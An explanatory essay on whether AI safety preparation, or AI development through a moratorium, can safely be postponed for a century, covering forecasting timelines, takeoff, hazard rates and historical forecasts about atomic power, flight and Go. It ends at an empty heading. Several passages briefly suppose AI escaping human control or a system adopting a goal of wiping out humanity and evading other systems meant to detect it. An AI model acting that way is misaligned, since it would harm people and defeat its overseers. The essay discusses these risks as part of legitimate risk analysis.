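# Can AI Development Safely Be Put Off for a Century?

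## The two questions and how they arose

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies are trying to build systems that match and then surpass human experts at intellectual work. Many researchers think such systems could cause a catastrophe, either because people misuse them or because people lose control of them. People have long disagreed about how soon this could happen, and their dispute has led to two proposals for putting things off. Both tend to involve a century, but they have little else in common.

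One proposal is to postpone preparation. If dangerous AI is a hundred years away, today's researchers and governments can leave the safeguards to a later generation. The AI researcher Andrew Ng took roughly this line when he compared worry about superhuman AI to worry about "overpopulation on the planet Mars". The computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes this remark to rebut it in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019).

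The other proposal is to postpone AI itself through a *moratorium*, an enforced halt to some or all development of the most capable ("frontier") systems. According to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people have signed a call by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute for a ban on *superintelligence*, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The signatories set conditions for lifting the ban but no date, so a century is only one guess at how long it would last. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise kill the patient, and tries to work out when to operate.

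The proposal to postpone preparation rests on a forecast that AI is about a century away. Supporters of a moratorium instead want to delay development for a century by choice, and most of them fear that AI is close.

An answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Suppose everyone knew that AI with human-level general ability (often called artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would take 200 years. Nobody would need a moratorium today, yet preparation might already be late. *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that it would be little consolation that AGI was 200 years away if *safe* AGI were 250 years away. If governments could instead hold AI back for a century, that would be no reason to postpone preparation, since much of the value of a halt lies in the safety work people do during it. And someone certain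 that preparation must begin now can still oppose a moratorium, because they expect it to collapse or expect a dangerous leap when it ends.

### From Good's machine to automated research

The idea behind both proposals is about sixty years old. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that would far surpass the cleverest person in all intellectual activities. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, it could design even better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early.

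By the 2010s no one had built human-level AI, and some leading researchers had concluded that the danger was remote or even imaginary. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought it was centuries away, and a panel of researchers for the AI100 project wrote that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. MIRI replied that Brooks had also called every prediction in the field a guess, and that extreme uncertainty about a date is no reason to think it is distant.

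In 2026 the leading laboratories say they are near the point that Good had in mind. In July more than 1,200 of their employees signed a statement that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research" (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). In September Anthropic said that its own model Claude leads 26% of its model research and development (ABC News, *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026). In November METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)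 also opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

### Which capability, and when

The question "When will AI arrive?" has many answers, because the particular abilities that matter for safety arrive at different times.

A *dangerous capability* is an ability of an AI system that could cause or enable a catastrophe. Developers name some of these in advance in their published safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Other examples are expert-level cyberattack and escape from human control.

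Different AI capabilities need not arrive together, and so far they haven't. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its Mythos Preview model had found more than ten thousand serious software flaws in the first weeks of a security project, faster than defenders could patch them. But the company's models were still much worse than people at choosing which research goals to pursue, and Anthropic wrote of AI that designs its own successor, "We are not there yet." A government that had defined "the arrival of AI" as a system that can design its own successor, and had timed all its preparations for that, would have been unprepared for the discovery of these software flaws.

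A single capability can have several arrival dates, depending on who defines it. ABC News found that some companies define *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds better AI, as any contribution by AI to the next model, while others count only full autonomy. On the loose definition, it has been going on for years, as the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun pointed out. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the strict definition, no human intervention at all, and describes a present in which people still set the research priorities and judge the results. Even when a company sets a threshold in advance, it can be unclear afterward whether a model has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low,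 but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

### Timelines, lower bounds and preparation

In this field, a *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date at which a named capability arrives. MIRI quotes a typical one from a 2013 survey of the most cited authors in AI. Assuming uninterrupted scientific progress, their median answers gave AI a 10% chance of matching or beating a typical person at most jobs by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. Forecasters often give only one point on the curve. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark puts the chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%. That leaves less than 40% for later dates or never, without specifying how that probability is spread. This point doesn't belong on the 2013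 curve because the two forecasts concern different capabilities.

A *lower bound* is the earliest date by which a dangerous capability might arrive, and it is meaningful only when given with a probability. In the 2013 survey, a 10% chance by 2024 means 90% confidence that the capability would not arrive by then. A lower bound with 95% confidence would be earlier.

People who say that AI is fifty years away usually mean their median estimate, but how long it is safe to wait depends on the early end of their distribution. Suppose two forecasters both give 2100 as their median, but one puts 5% of the probability before 2035 and the other puts 5% before 2085. They disagree by fifty years about how long it is safe to wait. Bostrom complained at the time that the 2013 survey put too little probability on late dates. He thought that a 10% chance of no human-level AI by 2075, or even by 2100, was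 too low. Even if he was right, the lower bound need not be later, because the extra probability on late dates could come from the middle decades and leave the early ones unchanged.

*Preparation time* is the number of years it takes, from the start of work, to develop adequate safeguards and put them in place. Russell illustrates it with an asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on a defence, since nobody can say in advance how long it will take. The uncertainty is arguably worse with AI, because people cannot yet fully specify what an adequate safeguard would be, so preparation includes finding out how much work is needed.

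*Takeoff* is the period from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence. A "fast" takeoff lasts months to a few years. The speed of takeoff is separate from the timeline. MIRI's analogy is that a person can believe quantum computers will upend cybersecurity very soon after they arrive without believing they will arrive soon. Bostrom similarly doubted that AI takeoff would begin soon but expected it to be fast, and some reviewers mistook the second belief for a prediction that the danger was imminent.

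The length of takeoff determines how much preparation can wait for better information. Suppose AI research is automated in 2090. If takeoff then lasts thirty years, engineers can study each new generation of systems and build safeguards to fit it. If it lasts one year, nearly everything has to be ready by 2090. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) calculates that superintelligence would arrive within a year on a naive extrapolation in which the present speed-up at Anthropic compounds. AISI is more cautious and holds that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

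### Overhang and hazard

*Overhang* is unused potential, such as cheap chips or known methods, that would let capability jump when a restriction such as a moratorium ends. If governments banned large training runs for ten years but let chip factories carry on, and the price of computing halved every two years, the same budget would buy 32 times as much computing when the ban ended. Developers could then make in one step the progress that would otherwise have taken ten years of smaller steps, with time to assess the results of each.

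A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Even a small yearly rate can make an event likely over a century. If an international halt has a constant 2% chance of breaking down each year, its chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.98^100, or about 13%. For a 90% chance of lasting the century, the yearly rate would have to be about 0.1%.

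It also matters whether a danger is a *state hazard*, which builds up with the time spent in some condition, or a *step hazard*, which comes with each advance to a stronger system, whenever that advance takes place. Asteroid impacts are the usual example of a state hazard, because the longer people live on Earth without a way to deflect asteroids, the likelier it is that one hits them. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Bostrom introduced this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and used the term "step risk" for what the philosopher Toby Ord calls "transition risk".

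Every year of delay adds state hazard, but it reduces step hazard only if somebody uses the year to make the step safer. Suppose the step to superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe if developers take it now, and the world meanwhile runs a 0.1% yearly risk of some other catastrophe that superintelligence would have prevented. Waiting a century then adds about 9.5% in state hazard. For the delay to reduce the total risk, a hundred years of safety work would have to bring the risk of the step down from 20% to below about 12%. These numbers are invented, and changing them can easily reverse the answer. People would also still have existing AI systems during a moratorium, so some of the state hazard would come from AI.

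### When each form of deferral would be safe

Postponing preparation would be safe if the wait plus the preparation time were no more than the lower bound on when the capability could arrive. If that bound were thirty years away and the work took twenty, people could wait ten years. If the work took forty, they would already be ten years late. Uncertainty about the two quantities adds up. Suppose a planner is 90% sure that the capability will not arrive within thirty years, and 90% sure that the work will take no more than twenty. Waiting ten years would still carry a risk of up to 20% that the work would not be finished in time.

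The lower bound must apply to the arrival of the earliest dangerous capability that the safeguards need to cover, which may come long before superintelligence. If takeoff could be fast, safeguards for superintelligence must also be nearly complete by the time AI can automate AI research. Waiting a whole century would therefore require strong grounds for a lower bound of more than a hundred years and a credible upper limit on the preparation time. The long median timelines that forecasters gave in the 2010s provide neither.

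Postponing AI itself does not depend on a forecast in the same way. A moratorium that held would impose a lower bound on when advanced AI could arrive, which is a large part of its appeal. For this to work, the halt would have to begin before the capability it is meant to prevent, and its yearly risk of collapse would have to stay very low for a hundred years in every country able to build frontier systems. It would have to end gradually enough, or with a small enough overhang, that capability did not jump past the safeguards. And people would have to use the time well enough to reduce the step hazard by more than the state hazard that built up while they waited.

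## The argument for preparing for early and rapid development

The case against waiting does not depend on a prediction that dangerous AI is near. It starts from uncertainty about the date:

1. Nobody knows when dangerous capability will arrive, and an early date is a real possibility.
2. Adequate safeguards take years to develop and put in place.
3. After the capability arrives, there may be little time to find and correct mistakes.
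4. Some of those mistakes may be irreversible.
5. People should therefore time their preparation to the early, fast case and not to the median date.

Preparing for early development makes sense because safeguards that are ready too late may be useless, whereas having them ready too soon wastes some money and effort. If being a year early were as bad as being a year late, the right date to aim for would be the median forecast arrival date. If each year late is 19 times as bad as each year early, the date with the lowest expected harm is the one that leaves only a 5% chance of earlier arrival. A fast takeoff and irreversible losses are reasons to think that being late is much worse than being early.

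For anyone thinking of waiting a century, the premise about when dangerous AI will arrive matters most. If there were plenty of time to correct mistakes after it arrived, people could leave some of the preparation until then, and if the mistakes were reversible, they could repair the damage. But even someone who expects a fast takeoff and irreversible losses could put the work off for decades if they knew that nothing dangerous would arrive before 2200. The argument therefore depends on a real chance of early arrival, not just uncertainty about the date. If dangerous AI could arrive at any time between 2200 and 2400, the date would be very uncertain, but nobody would have a reason to hurry.

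### What a median of a hundred years allows

If dangerous AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and the median arrival date is 100 years away, the yearly chance is about 0.7%. The chance that it arrives within t years is 1 − 2^(−t/100), which is about 19% for thirty years. We could be 95% confident only that it won't arrive within about the next seven years.

Preparation that takes thirty years has a 19% chance of being late if it begins today and a 43% chance if it begins in fifty years.

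On this model, to be 95% sure that advanced AI will not arrive within a century, a person would need a median estimate of about 1,350 years until its arrival (the value of M for which 2^(−100/M) = 0.95). Few people who call AI a distant prospect have a median anywhere near that long in mind.

In this model, waiting doesn't help anyone judge when advanced AI will arrive. After fifty years without it, the median arrival date is still a hundred years away, so anyone who puts off preparing because a hundred years seems far enough off will have the same reason to wait every year until it arrives.

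A constant yearly chance is a crude assumption, since technologies build on earlier work and funding rises and falls. Forecasters usually use a probability distribution that peaks fairly soon and has a long tail. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over the world if its aims were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. If the remaining 20% is split equally between the two ends, he gives about a 10% chance to a wait of under three years and about a 10% chance to a wait of more than a century. A century's wait is therefore likely enough to take seriously, but too unlikely to rely on.

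### Ruling out the early years

A distribution with a median of 100 years can also put almost no probability on the first thirty. Suppose that five breakthroughs remain, that work on each can begin only when the one before is complete, and that each then has the same constant yearly chance of being made. With the median still at 100 years, the chance of arrival within thirty years falls from 19% to about 1.4%, and the 95% lower bound rises from seven years to about 42. A 95% chance of no arrival within a century now requires a median of about 240 years instead of 1,350.

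Russell has reasoned in roughly this way, as quoted in *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson's 2020 review of his book. Russell's own timeline was about eighty years, and he was fairly confident of some "breathing space" because he thought superintelligence needed several major breakthroughs. He wanted the safety work to start anyway.

Physical limits can set an even clearer lower bound on how soon a problem could arise, and Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is persuasive because of them. Ng made the comparison in a 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, to explain why he did not work on preventing AI from "turning evil". He repeated it at a conference the next year, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. Nobody lives on Mars, and a colony of a thousand people growing by 3% a year would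 need more than 230 years to reach a million. Immigration could shorten that, but the departing ships would be visible to everyone. We can therefore be confident that Mars will not be overpopulated soon, and that there would be plenty of warning before it was.

AI has no such physical timetable. To justify a similar edge, someone would have to know which pieces are missing and the least time each could take to find. They would also have to know that researchers must find the pieces one after another and that AI itself won't speed up the search. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued in 2017 that people are unlikely to know this kind of thing until nearly all the pieces have been found.

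Yudkowsky once tested whether experts could predict AI progress well enough to rule out advances decades ahead. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. This was a fair test, because a model of progress good enough to rule something out for fifty years should also rule out many lesser things for two. After a silence, the panel tentatively named a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking the dishes, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only with common sense. Programs were then scoring between 50 and 60% on the schemas, and within a few months a new result had reached about 70%. The prediction had not failed, but it looked much less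 safe.

Russell objected to the Mars comparison because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies and governments already put huge resources into making AI more capable. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there.

Not knowing when dangerous AI will be developed is therefore no reason to conclude that it won't be soon. Uncertainty means spreading probability over many dates, including early ones, and only knowledge about what stands in the way can justify lowering the probability of the early dates. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky's book with Nate Soares, gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who could warn the United States of nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have said that the first would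 be ready in six years.

In 2015, Andrew Ng said that dangerous AI might be hundreds of years away, or maybe thousands, and that he didn't know. Even so, his range left out the next few decades. In February 2026, he expected AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can, such as learning to drive, to take decades, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*. The two remarks concern different capabilities, so they don't show that he moved one date by centuries. But a forecast of decades doesn't justify waiting a century to prepare.

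### Waiting for a signal

Russell's asteroid is due in 2069, so engineers who were certain that deflecting it would take twenty years could wait until 2049 to start. But nobody knows when advanced AI will arrive or how long preparing for it will take, so anyone who postpones the preparation needs another way to decide when to begin.

Yudkowsky argued in a 2017 essay that nothing will serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence. He cited a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students responded 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. Yudkowsky attributed the difference to fear of looking foolish. He wrote that smoke under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm is, but when an alarm rings everyone knows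 that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to leave.

He expected only ambiguous signs that AI was close. People can argue about any advance, because it may show that AI is close or only that the task was easier than it looked, as happened with chess when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Researchers can't rely on their own sense of difficulty either. Companies don't pay them well to do what has become easy, so their work will feel hard until AI arrives. He predicted that in the last years before then, sceptics would still object that no AI wrote computer science papers or held a truly sensible conversation.

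AI systems now do both, and the experts are as divided as ever. In September 2026 Ng called extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science" (Constantin, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, 2026). Two months later Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board, put the risk of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10% (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). That week *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that some experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027. A threshold a company sets in advance ought to work better as an alarm, but METR could not rule out that Anthropic's July models had already crossed one.

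This disagreement doesn't show that AI is near. Experts might well disagree in much the same way if it were fifty years off, which is why "wait until it's clear" is a poor rule. But Yudkowsky probably overstates how much depends on agreement, because governments sometimes act on disputed evidence. Constantin points out that the European Union's AI Act covers loss of control in the same recital as the engineering risks that Ng would rather prioritise.

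### Whether early work is worth doing

Ng's second reason for leaving the problem alone was that he did not know how to work on it productively. Hanson puts much more weight on this point. He thinks the asteroid comparison is wrong because astronomers know what an asteroid is, while people have heard only that some sort of AI "thing" will "interact" with them in some way at some future time. He compares this to a warning about nuclear weapons in the year 1500, and expects people to know a lot more a decade before the AI arrives. Engineers have almost always waited for a fairly concrete design before working out how to prevent particular failures, and advanced AI might turn out to be a collection of narrow services, none of which acts on a global scale. He advises collecting general resources and waiting.

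Some of this is right. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), had already called the problem "nearsightedness". The further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, so a researcher who starts early may pick the wrong risk or the wrong approach, or may work hard on something that later tools make easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

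But Ord also listed kinds of work that are worth more when done early: correcting a wrong course before people have gone far along it, improving skills and organisations, and recruiting people who will recruit others. An hour of early recruitment could well produce a hundred hours of work later. He added, with less confidence, that some research has to proceed in stages, so adding more people at the end cannot make up for a late start. Even specific research can be worth doing early if it shows whether a risk is credible or attracts other scientists to the field.

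On this account, Hanson's general resources are a form of preparation, and somebody has to start collecting them. They also have to be spent in time. On the constant-chance model with a median of 100 years, a fund that plans to start spending in thirty years has a 19% chance of starting too late. A saver can avoid this risk only by knowing when the decade of better information has begun, which requires a signal that Yudkowsky expects never to come. If takeoff is fast, even a correct signal may leave too little time to turn money into working safeguards.

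Hanson's objection has also lost some force since 2020. Researchers can now test safeguards on AI systems that already do much of what people once worried about, whereas nobody in 1500 had a small reactor to experiment on. Early work is most useful if dangerous capability arrives soon, which is also when there is least time to do it. That capability would probably come from something like today's systems, so today's research is likely to apply to it. If it arrives in a century, the design may be unrecognisable, and Hanson's objection may hold for most of the technical work.

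Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, turned this into a calculation. He compared an extra unit of work aimed at human-level AI arriving "soon", within twenty years, with one aimed at AI arriving "later", twenty to seventy years away. When nobody knows even roughly how hard a problem is, he assumed, the chance of solving it rises with the logarithm of the total effort. Going from 10 researchers to 100 then helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, and one more researcher matters most where there are few. The value of soon-work relative to later-work is the product of three ratios:

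p(soon)/p(later) × n(soon)/n(later) × r(later)/r(soon)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant work done today would be to it, and r is the total effort people will have put into the problem by the time they need the answer. Cotton-Barratt asked a handful of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The median ratios were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these estimates, early arrival was less than a quarter as likely as later arrival, but extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, mainly because many more people would have a chance to work on the later problem.

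That calculation assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much others do in future. In a second model, Cotton-Barratt assumed instead that effort grows exponentially and that early work adds to that growth. Work on the later scenario was then about 50% more valuable than work on the early one. He expected the truth to lie between the two models.

The inputs are very uncertain. With the lowest estimate anyone gave for each ratio, soon-work in the first model is worth about an eighth as much as later-work, and with the highest it is worth about 150 times as much. The useful conclusion is just that an unlikely scenario can still deserve a large share of the effort, because nobody will get another chance to prepare for it.

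Cotton-Barratt also pointed out why people might neglect such work even if they accepted the calculation. If early arrival has a 1% chance, then 99 times out of 100 the researchers who prepared for it will seem to have wasted their time, and even the 1% estimate will probably look too high in hindsight.

### Whether the argument proves too much

If a small chance of disaster is enough to demand action, people will have to prepare for almost anything. Ng made this objection in his 2023 *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. He wrote that most arguments that AI could cause extinction amount to "it could happen". He couldn't prove that AI won't kill everyone, but he also couldn't prove that radio waves from Earth won't lead aliens to find and destroy us.

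Ng proposed multiplying out the steps instead. He gave less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that a leading AI system would adopt a goal that involved wiping out humanity, less than 1 in 100 that other AI systems would fail to detect or stop it, and less than 1 in 100 that it would gain the means. The product is 1 in 10 million over a century. Ng offered this to illustrate the method, not as a definitive answer, but he did believe the risk was vanishingly small.

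The method is sound, and the argument for early preparation depends on it too. Suppose advanced AI has a 19% chance of arriving within thirty years, the risk of catastrophe is 5% if it arrives when the world is unprepared, and early work would cut that risk by a tenth. The work then lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 1 in 1,000. If Ng's 1 in 10 million replaces the first two numbers, the reduction is 1 in 100 million. Uncertainty about the arrival date is not enough to close a gap that large, so anyone who argues for early preparation also has to show that advanced AI would be dangerous, not just that it could happen.

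Ng's figure depends heavily on treating the steps as nearly independent. If one leading system acquires a dangerous goal through a common training method, the systems meant to catch it may have the same fault. A system capable enough to evade them may also be capable enough to get the means to act on its goal. If the first step happened, the other two could be much more likely than 1 in 100.

A small probability can easily justify preparation that consists of paying a few researchers, but remaking an industry requires a larger one. Hanson complained that Russell presented his request as the smaller kind of preparation when he was really asking to remake the industry, since Russell wants the whole field to stop building machines that pursue fixed objectives. A century-long moratorium would need an even stronger case.

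The argument gives the early case extra weight in proportion to its probability and the harm it would do, whereas worst-case reasoning would plan for the most damaging outcome however unlikely. Ord says a government minister who picks whichever credible timeline suits them is like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to hedge against early arrival. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone beyond hedging and started betting that AI will arrive early. A book, for example, takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time, so the book still keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

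One LessWrong commenter on *Broad Timelines* thought that most people should focus on short timelines anyway, and that this work would generally do little harm if AI came late. Another commenter doubted this. They wrote that Anthropic and other companies say AI could come soon, argue that they should therefore be at the forefront to make it safe, and then push the forefront forward. The argument for early preparation does not support pushing the forefront forward, because faster development leaves less time to prepare.

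## Technologies that experts thought far off

To rule out the early decades, a forecaster has to know what obstacles remain, and experts are the most likely to know. But some experts have called a technology remote or hopeless only a few years before someone built it. Retellings have exaggerated the best-known examples, so their dates and wording need checking.

### Atomic power

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, reviewed 25 years of work on turning one element into another in a talk to the British Association. *The Times*, as quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in this process "was talking moonshine". *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), has "the merest moonshine". According to an agency report printed in New Zealand, the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting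 the Atom* (1933), experiments had already proved the hopes to be moonshine. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, Rutherford stressed that he was speaking only of the methods and knowledge available at the time.

With that qualification, he was right. The newest method was to fire protons at light elements such as lithium. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used more energy than it yielded. Europhysics News (2011) likewise states that the remark is true of single reactions and that only a chain reaction would make it false.

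Rutherford gave no date and dismissed only the methods then known. Later readers took him to mean that no method would work for a very long time, which doesn't follow. Higher up the same page, the *Nature* report gave a clue to the method that did work when it predicted that the neutron, discovered only the year before, would prove "a very powerful weapon of research".

Rutherford may not have believed his own dismissal of nuclear energy. The historian John Jenkin, whose paper Backreaction summarises, argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release this energy and deliberately played the prospect down because he dreaded the weapon that would follow. This is a guess about his motives, but if it is right, his famous dismissal was not a sincere forecast.

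The *Times* report annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently left Germany for London. While crossing a street, he realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. In the popular version, this happened the morning after Rutherford's speech. The historian Lisa Jardine notes in *A Point of View* that Szilard told the story in two ways, with the idea coming either on 12 September or in early October, after weeks of brooding. She finds the later date more plausible.

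Szilard had a mechanism for a chain reaction but did not see how to find an element that would sustain it, according to his own account, quoted in UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*. The patent he applied for in 1934 described neutrons passing back and forth between carbon and beryllium, and it relied on a particle made of two neutrons that nobody had observed. A physicist who read the patent then would have had good reason to doubt it.

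Szilard had expected atomic power for five years, longer than almost anyone, but by the end of 1938 he doubted it too. According to his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, he tested indium, one of his last hopes, and found that neutrons did not split it. On 21 December he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw the patent. That same month in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found signs that neutrons split uranium, the discovery that made atomic power possible. Szilard heard about it in January and cancelled the withdrawal.

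Szilard now wanted physicists to keep the subject secret, and his colleague Isidor Rabi passed the request to Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", by which he meant about 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard recalled that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming that a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

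On 3 March 1939, Szilard and Walter Zinn showed in one afternoon that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Fermi then led the team that built the first reactor. Herbert Anderson, a member of the team, dates the first self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942. That was less than four years after Fermi said "Nuts!" and a little over nine years after Rutherford said "moonshine".

Fermi's 10% may have been a reasonable estimate, since things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. The story also comes only from Szilard, and it flatters him. But even if Fermi's estimate was exactly right, it could not have justified waiting, because a planner who wants to be 95% sure that something won't happen can't accept a 10% chance that it will.

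The nuclear case also shows how hard it is to count the breakthroughs that remain. Nobody in 1933 could have listed the steps to a reactor, because the decisive one, the discovery of fission, was unexpected. The problems after that were mostly practical. For example, ordinary water absorbed too many neutrons, and by July 1939 Szilard's calculations suggested that graphite would work better.

### Powered flight

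Wilbur Wright's pessimism is better evidence than Rutherford's, because he gave a number. According to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, he admitted in 1908 to telling his brother Orville in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in December 1903. Wright was famous by the time he told this story at his own expense, seven years after the remark, so hindsight may have influenced the figure. He was probably expressing discouragement more than making a considered forecast. Still, few people in 1901 knew more about the problem.

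In a letter to the engineer Octave Chanute on 1 January 1908, published as *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wilbur also wrote that he still expected anyone else to need "at least five years" to find an independent solution. He had some reason for confidence, since three rival enthusiasts had predicted two years earlier that someone in France would surpass the Wrights within three months, and nobody had.

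Twelve days after that letter, Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre in France, and in 1909 Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel. Whether either flight proves Wilbur wrong is debatable, since Farman's was far shorter than the 24 miles the Wrights had covered in 1905, and the French had watched Wilbur fly before Blériot's crossing. But rivals were clearly catching up faster than he expected. The three enthusiasts had been much too optimistic and Wilbur was probably too pessimistic about the same race, so a forecaster who had learned only to distrust enthusiasts would have been misled.

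### Go

In 1997, soon after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told a reporter that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat people at the board game Go. According to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one in March 2016, nineteen years after Hut's estimate.

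Hut was a Go enthusiast, not an AI researcher, and he said only that it might take that long, although people often quote this as a failed expert forecast. He had good reason to be pessimistic, because chess programs worked by searching through enormous numbers of moves, and Go has far too many possible moves for that. The MetaFilter thread *the machinery that was built up for computer chess is pretty useless* takes its title from a remark to this effect. As with atomic power, the objection was correct about the existing method. AlphaGo added neural networks that learned which moves and positions were promising, so it needed to search far less.

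Progress in the preceding years gave little sign that a program would soon beat a professional Go player on equal terms. In March 2013, the program Crazy Stone beat the Japanese professional Yoshio Ishida, but only with a four-stone head start, a large handicap at that level. About two and a half years later, a program beat a professional without a handicap.

### Promises that came too early

AI experts have predicted advances too early at least as often as too late. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two of the field's founders, knew the technology as well as anyone, but both were badly wrong. Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within twenty years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation.

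In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. It took until 2022 for a laboratory experiment to get more energy out of the fuel than its lasers had delivered.

Self-driving cars are a more recent example. *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, collects predictions about them. Elon Musk said in 2015 that Teslas would be fully autonomous by 2017. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a licence. By 2019 he was talking about a gradual introduction over 30 to 50 years.

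Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. Brooks reports in *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014) that experts' predictions did not differ from those of non-experts, and that the predictions tended strongly to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the date they were made. If forecasters in 1960 and in 2010 both say "about twenty years", the number probably reflects how people make forecasts more than what they know about AI.

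MIRI pointed out an inconsistency in an article by Brooks, who concluded that "no one knows, they just guess" but also called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years".

Seventy years of failure to build human-level AI lower the chance that it arrives next year, but by less than one might think. Suppose the yearly chance of success is constant but unknown, and that in 1956, when the field held its founding workshop, every value from 0 to 1 was equally likely. After n years of failure, the chance of success within the next m years is then m/(n + m + 1), a form of Laplace's rule of succession. After 70 years of failure, the chance for the next twenty years is 20/91, or about 22%. It would take about 1,900 years of failure to be 95% confident that the next century will pass without success.

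This calculation uses only the broken promises and ignores everything else known about AI, including all the recent progress, so 22% is not a serious forecast. The broken promises alone are much too little evidence that AI development can safely be put off for a century.

A long wait for an invention doesn't always mean that something large is missing. The writer Brian Potter, quoted by (Roughly) Daily, gives the example of the maser, the microwave forerunner of the laser. The science and technology it needed had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes had the insight to combine them. In such a case, the invention could come in any year. A forecaster who saw decades pass without a maser might have wrongly concluded that physicists still lacked some major discovery.

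### A list made in advance

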